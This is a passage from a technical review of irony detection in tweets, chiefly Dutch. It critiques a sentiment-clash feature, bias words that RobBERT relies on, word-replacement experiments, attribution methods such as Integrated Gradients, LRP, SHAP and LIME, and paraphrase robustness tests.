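### The sentiment-clash feature

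The Ghent team also tried to give its classifiers the missing comparison directly. For irony by clash, annotators had marked the target, the part of the tweet that people usually judge in a way that conflicts with the tweet's words of praise or blame. In "I love it when my paper gets rejected", the target would be "my paper gets rejected".

To estimate how people normally feel about a target, the team collected up to 500 other tweets that mentioned it and ran a sentiment classifier on them. The shares of positive, neutral and negative tweets became a vector. The team then counted the positive, neutral and negative dictionary words in the rest of the original tweet, turned these counts into a second vector and calculated the cosine distance between the two:

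distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose that of 500 tweets about rejected papers, 75 are positive, 100 neutral and 325 negative. The target's vector is u = (0.15, 0.20, 0.65), with a length of 0.70. The rest of the tweet contains one sentiment word, "love", so v = (1, 0, 0). The product u · v is 0.15, and the distance is 1 − 0.15/0.70, or about 0.78. If tweets about accepted papers had the reverse distribution, (0.65, 0.20, 0.15), the distance for "I love it when my paper gets accepted" would be only 0.07, because "love" would not clash with the usual sentiment about the target.

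The team tested the clash feature in an ensemble, which trains a separate classifier on each feature group and combines their votes, weighting each vote by the classifier's F1 on the training data and its confidence in the answer. The best ensemble scored about 0.71 without the clash feature and 0.76 with it. Adding the large XLM-RoBERTa raised this to 0.78, one point more than that model scored alone.

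The gain from 0.71 to 0.76 is not evidence for a usable detector, because annotators marked targets only in ironic tweets. The feature was zero for every non-ironic tweet, including those in the test set, so any other value revealed that a human had judged the tweet ironic. For example, "I love it when my paper gets accepted" would have had a value of zero because nobody marked a target in it, even though its actual distance was 0.07.

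The team later replaced the marked targets with phrases that a parser had found, such as noun groups and verb phrases, and the full ensemble's score rose to 0.79. However, these phrases counted only where they overlapped with a marked target, so the non-ironic tweets still had zeros. The method now provided a target with a known sentiment for 1,254 of the 2,783 ironic tweets. A rule that labelled exactly those tweets ironic and all others not ironic would have a macro F1 of about 0.70 without using the sentiment.

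Some of the team's other results fit this explanation. Keeping only the most specific phrase in each tweet lowered the score, even though "walking your dog in the rain" predicts people's feelings better than "dog" does. The team suggests that more phrases give more chances of finding a strong contrast. In real use, extra phrases would also give more chances of a false alarm, but here they could only raise the values for ironic tweets.

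The 2022 study had used a simpler version of the feature, which gave each target the most common sentiment among its background tweets. For "drilled awake", 44% of these tweets were negative, 22% neutral and 33% positive, so the target counted as negative. The method chose the right sentiment for 84% of the targets it covered. But irony detection accuracy was 77.0% with both these automatic judgements and the correct ones from annotators, so getting the sentiment right seems to have mattered little. Of the 174 test tweets with a marked target, the SVM recognised 89.1% as ironic without the feature and 90.8% with it, a difference of about three tweets.

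A fair test would have to find targets automatically in both ironic and sincere tweets, which the team named as its next step. Sincere tweets can also contain a contrast. For example, one non-ironic tweet in the corpus reports that an exam "went pretty well", and the feature would signal a clash if most background tweets about exams are complaints.

### Errors on formulaic phrases and common knowledge

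The classifiers had already mistaken the exam tweet for irony. They made the same mistake with a night nurse's tweet about being pleased by compliments in a nursing home. Both tweets describe a good experience in a situation that most people would expect to be unpleasant.

Strong feeling also led the classifiers to label non-ironic tweets as ironic. Examples include "What a great match!" and a tweet by someone who loved singing along loudly to Mary J. Blige. The classifiers made the same mistake with some negative tweets, such as one about surviving a very long school day. The team concludes that the models respond more to the intensity of a sentiment than to whether it is positive or negative.

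Many of the words they rely on come from phrases Dutch speakers use to signal irony. "Zoveel zin in" ("so looking forward to it") occurred six times in training, always in ironic tweets, and "weer gezellig" (roughly "what a blast") nine times, 78% of them in ironic tweets. The team calls these phrases lexical triggers because they help readers notice the irony. "Toch" ("still" or "anyway") is on the same list. It occurred 205 times, 64% of them in ironic tweets, but the word is so common in ordinary Dutch that its link to irony may only be a bias of this corpus.

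The SVM depended on the exact form of such words. It missed the irony in tweets with "leeeuk" for "leuk" ("nice") and "yessss", although one of its features counted stretched spellings. Apart from this, the team found no clear difference between the kinds of tweet that the SVM and the pretrained models got wrong. These similar errors suggest that both kinds of classifier rely on much the same cues, and they are better evidence of this than the similar scores. However, the team compared the errors by reading examples, not by counting them.

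The missed irony often depended on common knowledge. One user praises a supermarket for selling organic products in plastic packaging, and the reader has to know that plastic harms the environment. Another welcomes an alarm that works over the internet, with hashtags about a power failure and no phone service. A third says they are doing "great" after learning 15 of 110 words. Background tweets can't easily supply this kind of knowledge, because few people will have written about learning exactly 15 words out of 110.

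The classifiers also succeeded on some tweets that seem to require knowledge. All the classifiers recognised the irony of a tweet that called a local rapper's television appearance a quick language course in standard Dutch. The team finds this impressive, but the tweet also mentions basic arithmetic, and school is a common topic of ironic tweets in this corpus. Removing the school words would show whether the classifiers needed them.

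The clash feature helped less with typical cases than the team had expected, because most tweets that obviously praise something bad were already classified correctly without it. It did correct a tweet that the fine-tuned models had missed, a complaint that begins "Nice!" and says that music keeps playing after the user closes iTunes. But the presence of an annotated target would have revealed this tweet's label, whatever people think of iTunes.

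Newer generative models can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Exploring the Transfer of Irony Explanation Generation from English to Dutch*, Maladry, Lefever and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 could explain Dutch irony using relevant facts about the world, while smaller open models often failed to produce those facts. Both GPT-4 and the smaller models sometimes gave circular explanations, for example that a text is ironic because its author expresses something ironically.

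### Adding grammar to multilingual BERT

Part-of-speech counts helped the Dutch SVM little, but they don't capture how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Dependency syntax describes these relations by linking each word to the one it depends on. In "my paper gets rejected", for example, "paper" depends on "rejected" as its subject. In *Multilingual Irony Detection with Dependency Syntax and Neural Models* (2020), Cignarella, Basile and colleagues tested whether such links help multilingual BERT, which was trained on 104 languages.

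They parsed tweets in four languages and joined the resulting dependency features to BERT's vectors. One version used all the features, another used only those that had worked best in simpler classifiers, and a third used a compressed form of the features. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs for the BERT models.

| Language | Single-word counts | Best hand-built features | BERT | BERT, all syntax | BERT, selected features | BERT, compressed features |
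|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.649 | 0.683 | 0.655 | 0.682 | 0.694 | 0.706 |
| Spanish | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.677 | 0.679 |
| French | 0.617 | 0.641 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Italian | 0.578 | 0.702 | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.696 |

Adding all the syntax features raised the score in every language, by 2.7 points in English, 1.5 in French, 0.5 in Spanish and 0.4 in Italian. Cignarella and colleagues conclude that syntax plays an important role in irony detection. The Spanish and Italian gains are too small to support that conclusion. The other two versions helped in English and Spanish but not in Italian, and the compressed features lowered the French score by nine points.

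Even the English gain may not come from grammar. Half of the dependency features include the words themselves, such as the pair of words attached to a verb, so they also give the model more word counts. The selected sets for English, French and Italian also contain plain character strings. The versions with added features pass everything through an LSTM, which the paper does not describe for plain BERT. A control with the same LSTM and randomly rearranged dependency links would separate the effect of grammar from these other changes.

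The gap between hand-built features and plain BERT varies much more by language than the effect of syntax does. The features were ahead by nearly three points in English and level in Italian, but BERT led by about 13 points in French and 12 in Spanish. The hand-built scores are probably too high, because Cignarella and colleagues tried every combination of ten feature sets with four kinds of classifier and appear to have chosen the best on the test tweets. The large French gap shows that the near-tie between word counts and pretrained models on Dutch tweets doesn't hold for every corpus.

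Cignarella and colleagues suggest that better parsing would make syntax more useful. The Italian dataset was the only one with any manually corrected parses, and simple classifiers did best on it. But adding syntax to BERT produced the smallest gain in Italian, and only about 1,400 of the 4,849 Italian tweets had corrected parses. Parsing errors are a problem in tweets because most parsers are trained on edited text and handle emoji and hashtags badly. In English, tokens that the parser tagged as symbols were 22% more common in the misclassified tweets than in the test set as a whole.

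## Removing and replacing the words a classifier relies on

The errors on Dutch tweets suggested that the classifiers respond more to strong positive wording than to a clash, but reading the errors can't show which words caused them. To test this, Maladry, Lefever and colleagues (2023), in *A Fine Line Between Irony and Sincerity*, listed the words that correlate with the ironic label, replaced or removed them, and recorded how this changed the predictions of RobBERT, one of the Dutch models.

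### Bias words in the Dutch tweets

The team reduced every word in the 4,453 training tweets to its dictionary form and calculated its phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are whether a tweet contains the word and whether its label is "ironic". If a ironic and b non-ironic tweets contain the word, and c ironic and d non-ironic tweets lack it, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

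A word that is equally common in both classes has a φ of 0, and a word that occurs in every ironic tweet and no others has a φ of 1. These were among the strongest:

| Word | Translation | φ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| goed | good | 0.106 | positive adjective |
| school | school | 0.094 | topical noun |
| weer | again | 0.091 | intensifier |
| fijn | nice | 0.088 | positive adjective |

Even the strongest of these correlations is weak. The square of φ is the share of the variation in the labels that a word accounts for, and for "goed" it is about 1%. A word that occurs in 80 of 1,000 ironic tweets and 30 of 1,000 non-ironic ones, for example, would have a φ of 0.11. It would be useful evidence where it occurs, since 73% of the tweets containing it would be ironic. But a rule that labels a tweet ironic only if it contains the word would be right just 52.5% of the time, because most ironic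 tweets don't contain it.

Most of the correlated words belong to the three categories in the table. The team counts interjections and exclamations as intensifiers. The topical nouns include "exam", "train" and "bus". (*Cross-Domain and Cross-Language Irony Detection* (2023) examines the same kind of topic bias in English, Spanish and Italian.) Links correlate with the non-ironic label, as do smiling, laughing and heart emoji. Most correlated phrases, such as "wat fijn" ("how nice"), contain a correlated word, so the team concentrated on single words.

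### Recall on tweets with bias words

The team then fine-tuned RobBERT on the training tweets with ten-fold cross-validation and looked separately at tweets that contained a positive adjective or an intensifier from the 50 most correlated words.

| Tweets | Ironic | Not ironic | Recall, ironic | Recall, not ironic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,208 | 2,245 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| With a listed adjective | 431 | 164 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
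| With a listed intensifier | 778 | 472 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

RobBERT found nearly all the ironic tweets with a listed adjective, but it also labelled 45% of the sincere ones ironic. Maladry and colleagues conclude that the model predicts irony too often when these words are present.

The words alone can't explain RobBERT's overall score. A rule that labelled a tweet ironic whenever it contained a listed intensifier would be 57% accurate, compared with 74% for RobBERT. The adjectives also don't explain most of RobBERT's false positives. Based on the figures in the table, it labelled about 584 sincere tweets ironic, and only about 74 of them contain a listed adjective.

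The base rates also make the unequal recall look less like a fault in the model. Of the tweets with a listed adjective, 72% were ironic, and RobBERT gave them an average irony probability of 0.748. Of the tweets with a listed intensifier, 62% were ironic, and the average probability was 0.643. Both averages are two to three points above the actual share of ironic tweets, which is within the margin of error.

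A model with accurate probabilities can easily have unequal recall, because it must turn each probability into a yes or no. The odds of irony in the adjective subset are 431 to 164, or about 2.6 to 1. If the other words in a tweet are twice as likely if it is sincere as if it is ironic, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, and "ironic" is still the better guess. The model labels a sincere tweet correctly only if the other words favour sincerity by more than 2.6 to 1, and many short tweets contain no evidence that strong.

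The adjectives seem to make RobBERT answer "ironic" more often without making it much worse at telling the two classes apart. The average of the two recall figures is 0.73 for tweets with a listed adjective, 0.71 for tweets with a listed intensifier and 0.74 for all tweets.

RobBERT may therefore be relying on a real correlation about as much as the data warrant. The averages don't prove this, since overconfidence on some tweets can cancel out underconfidence on others. A better check would group the tweets by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its actual share of ironic tweets. The team also chose the words from the same tweets it used to test the model, so some of the correlation is probably due to chance, and the share of irony among new tweets with these words would be a little lower.

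A classifier can respond accurately to this corpus and still make serious errors on other data. Suppose only 5% of the tweets with a positive adjective in an ordinary feed are ironic. With the same recall figures, the classifier would label about 47% of those tweets ironic, and nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

### When using a correlated word is a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use such correlations. *Competency Problems* (2021) holds that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. Irony data would meet this standard only if exactly half of the posts containing any given word, such as "love" or "again", were ironic. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this view with a causal one, in which a correlation is spurious if it has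 no direct causal explanation.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the causal view more precise with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question. In film reviews, both probabilities are low for a director's name, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. "Not" is rarely sufficient but often necessary, so even a perfect reader has to use it.

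Positive words in ironic posts resemble "not". The running example would not be ironic without "love", but adding "love" to an arbitrary post seldom makes it ironic. A classifier should therefore respond to "love", and doing so is a mistake only if it ignores what the writer claims to love.

Intensifiers are harder to categorize. Like the director's name, they are usually neither necessary nor sufficient. But the director's name correlates with sentiment because of how people collected the reviews, while an ironic writer may add "really" or "so" to make the irony clear. The intensifier is then evidence that the writer intended irony, even though removing it usually leaves the sentence ironic.

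These probabilities also affect how to test a model. Deleting a word and checking that the prediction stays the same is a fair test for a director's name but not for "love", because deleting "love" ought to change the prediction. To find out whether "love" alone is enough for the model, a tester has to change the words around it. Joshi and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on how the tester does this. They trained a large RoBERTa model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model was right on 94% of such pairs in ordinary data, but on 56% in a set built to expose reliance on shared words. The constructed pairs also contained grammatical structures that were rare in the training data, so the low score measured more than reliance on shared words.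 A set of sincere sentences about loving rejection could have the same problem.

### Replacing adjectives and removing intensifiers

Maladry and colleagues changed the two kinds of word in different ways. They replaced positive adjectives with synonyms that correlate less with irony, because these adjectives are often one side of the clash. To find synonyms, they took the 20 nearest words in a set of pretrained word vectors and checked them by hand, since words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts. The nearest word to "goed" ("good") was "slecht" ("bad"), and one suggestion for "gelukkig" ("luckily") was "helaas" ("unfortunately").

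They deleted the intensifiers, on the assumption that an ironic tweet usually stays ironic without them. The table gives the results.

| Tweets | Average irony probability | Recall, ironic | Recall, not ironic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed adjective | 0.748 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Least correlated synonym | 0.738 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Random synonym | 0.743 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| With a listed intensifier | 0.643 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
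| Intensifier removed | 0.565 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Replacing an adjective lowered the probability by at most one point. The team concludes that RobBERT has generalised the positive meaning of the adjectives instead of memorising individual words. This would be an advantage over word counts, which treat "good" and "nice" as unrelated.

The same result would occur if the adjective had little influence because the rest of the tweet already determined the prediction. The antonyms that the team discarded could have distinguished these explanations. If replacing "goed" with "slecht" sharply lowered the irony probability but replacing it with a synonym did not, the positive meaning must matter. If both replacements changed the probability only slightly, the adjective hardly matters.

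Removing intensifiers had a larger effect. RobBERT correctly labelled about 62 fewer ironic tweets and about 33 more sincere ones, so its accuracy on these tweets fell from 74% to 71%. The team takes this as further support for its hypothesis that RobBERT uses intense sentiment as a sign of irony.

Removing the intensifier lowered the average probability of irony by 8 points, less than half the gap in the data. Irony made up 62% of the tweets with a listed intensifier and 45% of the rest, a difference of nearly 18 points. The remaining words presumably still made irony more likely, for example because people often put intensifiers next to positive adjectives.

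The experiment doesn't establish that intensifiers matter more to RobBERT than adjectives do, because it deleted words from one group of tweets and replaced words in the other. Deleting a word also shortens a tweet and sometimes makes it ungrammatical, which could change the prediction by itself. Deleting the same number of neutral words from the same tweets would measure that effect.

Some of the deletions may also have weakened the irony. In one tweet, the writer complains that if a government agency does its job badly, "The unions are to blame for everything again" (translated). Besides intensifying the complaint, "again" implies that people have blamed the unions many times before. On Sperber and Wilson's account, this is part of what the writer is echoing. A classifier could therefore be right to give the tweet a lower irony probability without "again". Only relabeling the shortened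 tweets would show how often deletions weaken the irony.

### Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation

Replacing words requires choosing which words to change. Attribution methods avoid this choice by scoring how much each token contributes to a prediction. Maladry and colleagues used three such methods, including two variants of Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

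A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input value changes slightly. It can be zero even when the input matters a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if "love" has already pushed the probability of irony close to 1, making the word slightly stronger or weaker barely changes that probability.

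Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, which represents the absence of the words, to the actual text:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output, such as the probability of irony, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For text, each token has a vector of several hundred numbers, and the token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. The attributions of all the tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is 0.5 if the probability of irony is 0.9 for a tweet and 0.4 for the baseline.

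The path causes a difficulty with text, because the points between a word's vector and the baseline do not correspond to real words. A model may behave oddly on inputs unlike any it has seen. Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), from Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. At each step, the algorithm picks a neighbouring word and adjusts any of its numbers that would move away from the baseline. The attribution is then the sum of each gradient multiplied by the length of its step:

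DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on sentiment classifiers by masking the highest-scoring fifth of the words and measuring how far the prediction fell. They report that DIG did better than the original method in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception used a RoBERTa model. On all three datasets, DIG's advantage by this measure was smallest or absent for RoBERTa, which has the same design as RobBERT.

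The other variant is Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG). Maladry and colleagues describe it as measuring how activations in earlier layers influence those in the final layers. The documentation for Captum, a widely used attribution library, defines it differently, as Integrated Gradients applied to the inputs or outputs of a chosen layer. If that layer turns tokens into vectors, LIG is ordinary Integrated Gradients on those vectors.

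Later methods change the path again. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the usual methods move all the words towards the baseline at once. In the running example, "love" and "rejected" would fade together, so the model would never receive one at full strength without the other. It instead handles the words one at a time and uses the model's mask token as the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) keeps the idea of using real words but starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line. No comparison like the Dutch one has yet tested these methods on irony.

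Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no baseline text. It starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and passes it back through the network. Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2.

The Dutch study used the version in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020). Attention multiplies two sets of changing values, which would alter the total relevance, so the method rescales the relevance after each such step to keep the total constant. It then multiplies the relevance of each attention link by its gradient, discards negative products, averages over the attention heads and combines the layers. This gives each token a score for its influence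 on the special marker at the front of the text. The scores apply to one class at a time, and none is negative.

### Disagreements between the methods

The team compared the three methods on the same 50 tweets, half with a positive word and half with an intensifier. For each method, it counted the tweets in which the method gave weight to apparently irrelevant tokens or gave opposite-sign scores to parts of the same word or phrase.

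| Problem | DIG | LIG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant punctuation | 18 (36%) | 7 (14%) | 3 (6%) |
| Irrelevant function words | 26 (52%) | 17 (34%) | 7 (14%) |
| Opposite signs within a word or phrase | 30 (60%) | 18 (36%) | cannot occur |

In a tweet about road salt with the phrase "weer eens lekker goed" (roughly "really did a great job again"), DIG gave some words positive scores and others negative ones, while LRP marked the whole phrase as the main reason for the prediction. Maladry and colleagues judged LRP the most meaningful of the three methods and used it for most of their further analysis.

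The comparison is a better test of how sensible the scores look to people than of how accurately they describe RobBERT. If RobBERT uses a comma to predict irony, a correct method should give the comma a high score, but that would count as an error in the table. The last row also favours LRP, because a method without negative scores can't produce opposite signs. Opposite signs may be accurate, since RobBERT could well treat one part of a phrase as evidence of irony and another as evidence of sincerity.

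Deleting the words that each method ranks highest would be a more direct test, since removing the words RobBERT relies on should change its prediction most. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a large change may occur only because the altered input is unlike the model's training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish this effect from a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. Maladry and colleagues describe the same problem as the main limitation of their study.

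### What RobBERT's predictions depend on

The team examined another 100 tweets by hand and averaged each sub-word token's LRP score over the training corpus. Of the 254 tokens that averaged above 0.75, 111 (44%) had a positive meaning. Intensifiers, interjections and exclamations also scored highly, particularly next to a positive word. Adding an intensifier raised the score, but replacing an adjective with a stronger one such as "fantastisch" hardly changed it. This agrees with the removal experiment and suggests that RobBERT responds to the combination of praise and emphasis.

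The same combination led the classifier to label sincere tweets as ironic. In one, the writer described a friend's visit as "really veery nice", and "heel" ("very") and "gezellig" ("pleasant") both got high scores for irony.

Positive emoji had the opposite effect. A ":D" counted towards sincerity, even though it expresses a similar feeling to "great", so RobBERT is not simply measuring how positive a tweet is. Smiling emoji were more common in the non-ironic training tweets, and the model seems to have learned that pattern. Collecting tweets by hashtag may have strengthened the pattern, since a writer who adds #sarcasm has less need for an emoji to show that they are joking.

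The preference for positive words is not a general property of irony classifiers. *Does Anyone See the Irony Here?* trained separate models on labels from different groups of annotators. The models trained on labels from American and Australian annotators were more likely to label a text ironic if it contained negative sentiment.

Attributions did not always follow the correlations in the training data. "School" had the second-highest φ but an average LRP score of only 0.07, while a token for "conservative" averaged 0.95. The team suggests that intensifiers and adjectives in the same tweets receive most of the relevance. When it removed "again" from the tweet about unions, for instance, the relevance moved to "unions". A low score therefore doesn't prove that RobBERT makes no use of a word. If two words are each enough for a prediction, a method may assign relevance to only one of them. The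 team found that scores tended to concentrate on one or a few words.

Two words for unpleasant things, "wereldoorlog" ("world war") and "dictatuur" ("dictatorship"), had high irony scores, although they are not typical topics of the corpus. The average score of "tandarts" ("dentist") rose from 0.69 to 1 when the team replaced a highly correlated adjective with a less correlated synonym. Maladry and colleagues think RobBERT may connect positive adjectives with negative topics to some extent, but only for the most extreme contrasts and the most popular targets of irony.

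These scores are weak evidence of a connection. LRP divides a limited amount of relevance among the words, so "dentist" may have gained relevance only because the new adjective received less. RobBERT may also have learned to associate "dentist" and "dictatorship" with irony, regardless of what the writer thinks of them.

A more basic problem with any method that gives each word a single number is that the numbers may not show whether the model relies on a combination of words. For example, suppose a model's irony score is x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if "love" is present, x₂ is 1 if "rejected" is present, and each is 0 otherwise. The score is 1 only when both words occur. For a text containing both, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 for each variable gives each word 0.5. It gives the same attributions for a second model that adds 0.5 for each of the two words present, whatever else the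 text contains, even though only the first model needs the combination.

Changing the two words separately would distinguish these models. A tester could compare the scores for loving a rejection, loving an acceptance, hating a rejection and hating an acceptance. If the words contribute independently, replacing "accepted" with "rejected" changes the score by the same amount after "love" as after "hate". If the model responds to the clash, the replacement should raise the score after "love" and lower it after "hate", because hating an acceptance is also a clash. The same test would work for RobBERT with "dentist" and "birthday party".

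### Training on the modified tweets

The team also used the changed tweets as extra training data. These tweets had less common synonyms and less intense sentiment, so training on them might have taught RobBERT to recognise subtler irony. Adding 1,986 of them raised macro F1 on the held-out test set from 0.721 to 0.722, averaged over five training runs. Individual runs differed by 2 to 3 points, so a gain of 0.1 points is far too small to show that the extra data helped.

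Maladry and colleagues suggest that the test set could not show a benefit because its tweets have the same biases as the training tweets. We can estimate this effect from the removal experiment. Suppose training produced a model that classified tweets with intensifiers exactly as RobBERT classified them without the intensifiers. It would miss another 8% of the ironic tweets and get another 7% of the sincere ones right. It would be more accurate than RobBERT on these tweets only if fewer than 47% of them were ironic. In the Dutch corpus 62% are, so the less biased model would score lower. In a feed where 10% are ironic, it would be right on about 68% of these tweets, compared with about 62% for RobBERT.

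The extra data may also have been poorly suited to correcting RobBERT's false alarms. An ironic tweet without its intensifier can teach a model that irony doesn't need emphasis. But the false alarms come from sincere tweets with emphasis, and removing intensifiers adds no examples of those. More sincere tweets with phrases like "really great" would address the errors directly.

For future work, the team proposes a similar approach using pairs of tweets in which a small change makes an ironic tweet sincere or the reverse. "I love it when my paper gets accepted" would be paired with the running example. Since "love" would occur equally often in both classes, a model could reduce its loss only by using the rest of the sentence. Such pairs are difficult to write for more creative tweets. The model would also have to be tested on a set with a different bias, since the old shortcut would still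 improve its score on the original one.

### Masking, substitution and paraphrase

The Dutch results come from one model and one corpus. Ortega-Bueno, Fersini and Rosso (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformer-Based Models to Different Linguistic Perturbations*, compared several models on several corpora, including the SemEval-2018 tweets. They changed the texts in three ways. Masking replaces a bias word with wildcard characters or BERT's mask token. Substitution replaces it with another word that fits the context. Paraphrase rewords the text, with the aim of keeping its meaning. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for substitution and paraphrase and had people check the output.

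All three kinds of change affected the models' predictions, substitution and paraphrase most of all. RoBERTa and BERTweet were the most robust overall. After the changes, ironic texts were harder to classify than non-ironic ones, and the SemEval tweets were the hardest corpus.

Substitution had a strong effect here, while synonyms had almost none on RobBERT, and the different kinds of replacement may explain why. Maladry and colleagues allowed only positive synonyms for positive adjectives, but a word can fit its context without being a synonym. For example, "hate" fits in "I ___ it when my paper gets rejected", but it makes the post sincere. The smaller effect of masking is consistent with this explanation, since the model can still rely on the other words when one is hidden, whereas a new word can point to the opposite label.

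### SHAP and LIME

Ortega-Bueno and colleagues also looked for a relationship between prediction errors and changes in attribution scores. They used two methods that work on any classifier because they require only its inputs and outputs.

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff fairly among players. A word's score is the average change in the output when the word joins a set S of the other words:

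φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of words, f(S) is the expected output when the model knows only the words in S, and the factorials weight the sets so that every order of adding words counts equally. (φ here has nothing to do with the phi coefficient.)

Suppose we consider only "love" and "rejected", and the probability of irony is 0.40 with neither word, 0.50 with only "love", 0.45 with only "rejected" and 0.90 with both. Adding "love" first raises the probability by 0.10, and adding it second raises it by 0.45, so its score is the average, 0.275. The score for "rejected", calculated the same way, is 0.225. The scores add up to the whole rise of 0.50, but a reader can't tell from them that 0.35 of it comes from having both words together.

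LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes random sets of words from a text and records the classifier's prediction for each version. It then fits a simple linear model g to these predictions by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered text, f(z) is the classifier's prediction and π(z) is a weight that is larger for versions closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the word scores.

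Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find spurious cues in a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts but relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism, so even someone who knew nothing about religion could see that relying on it would not generalise.

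LIME is less suited to irony because it uses a linear model, which adds up a separate contribution from each word. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text in question. A classifier that responds to a clash would be non-linear in this way, since the effect of "love" would depend on whether "rejected" is also present.

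Ortega-Bueno and colleagues report that the total variation of the attribution scores differed notably between original texts and texts with a masked or replaced bias word. Some difference is unavoidable because changing one word also alters how much the others contribute. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's scores are also uncertain because it chooses altered texts at random. Running LIME several times on an unchanged tweet would give a baseline for this random variation. Even if shifts in the scores were reliably related to errors, it would still be unclear whether the model had made a mistake or the tweet had stopped being ironic.

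### Whether a paraphrase keeps the irony

A paraphrase of an ironic post can keep either its literal meaning or its intended meaning. "I really enjoy having my manuscripts turned down" keeps the literal meaning of the running example and is still ironic. "It's frustrating when journals reject my work" keeps the intended meaning but is not ironic. A classifier that labels the second paraphrase "not ironic" is right, but a robustness test that reuses the original post's label would count that answer as an error.

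A paraphrase that keeps a sentence's literal meaning can still lose irony that depends on wording. "Yeah keeping cricket clean, that's what he wants" sounds as if the writer is repeating someone's claim. "He wants to ensure that cricket remains free of corruption" makes the same claim but no longer sounds like a repetition, and many readers would take it as sincere. Rewording a formulaic phrase such as the Dutch "zoveel zin in" can also remove the irony.

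Older rewriting systems lost much of a sentence's content along with its tone. In *A Neural Approach to Irony Generation* (2019), one system turned "wow i love feeling like the biggest dumbass on earth" into "i am sure you are going to be a good day". Annotators usually marked such outputs as non-ironic, so the systems scored well at removing irony. GPT-3.5 keeps the content far better, but a fluent rewrite that keeps the content may still drop an exaggeration or an echo.

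Ortega-Bueno and colleagues had people check the new texts for linguistic correctness and contextual coherence, but a text can meet both standards without being ironic. If some posts lost their irony, that would also help explain why results worsened most for the ironic class, since rewriting can easily remove irony but will rarely add it. The SemEval tweets are especially vulnerable to this because more than a quarter of the ironic ones were already unrecognisable as ironic without their hashtags.

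Paraphrasing can also change models' predictions on tasks where it is much less likely to change the correct label. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) tested whether models still correctly classify one sentence as following from another after a rewording. RoBERTa's prediction changed on just under 8% of 1,126 paraphrased examples, and simpler models' predictions changed on 15 to 17%. The pretrained models' predictions were also more likely to change if they were initially wrong. If an irony classifier changes 8% of its predictions after paraphrasing, the cause may therefore be only ordinary sensitivity to wording.

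New labels would solve most of this problem. Readers who haven't seen the originals could judge the paraphrases, and the test could then use only those they still find ironic. For example, a classifier might recognise 80 of 100 ironic tweets but label only 65 of their paraphrases ironic. With the old labels, its recall falls from 0.80 to 0.65. But if readers find only 80 of the paraphrases ironic, including all 65 that the classifier labelled ironic, its recall on the paraphrases is 0.81, which is no lower than on the originals.

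## Comparing model attributions with the words human readers mark

The Dutch study compared attribution methods mainly by how sensible their scores looked. A stricter check is to compare the scores with the words that readers say make a text ironic. In 2024, Maladry and colleagues had annotators mark these trigger words in 200 of the SemEval tweets, with the irony hashtags removed. They conclude that fine-tuned models can identify the trigger words with relative success. But the annotators marked about half the words in a tweet, so random scores would have fallen on marked words about as often as the models' scores did.

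### Trigger words in 200 tweets

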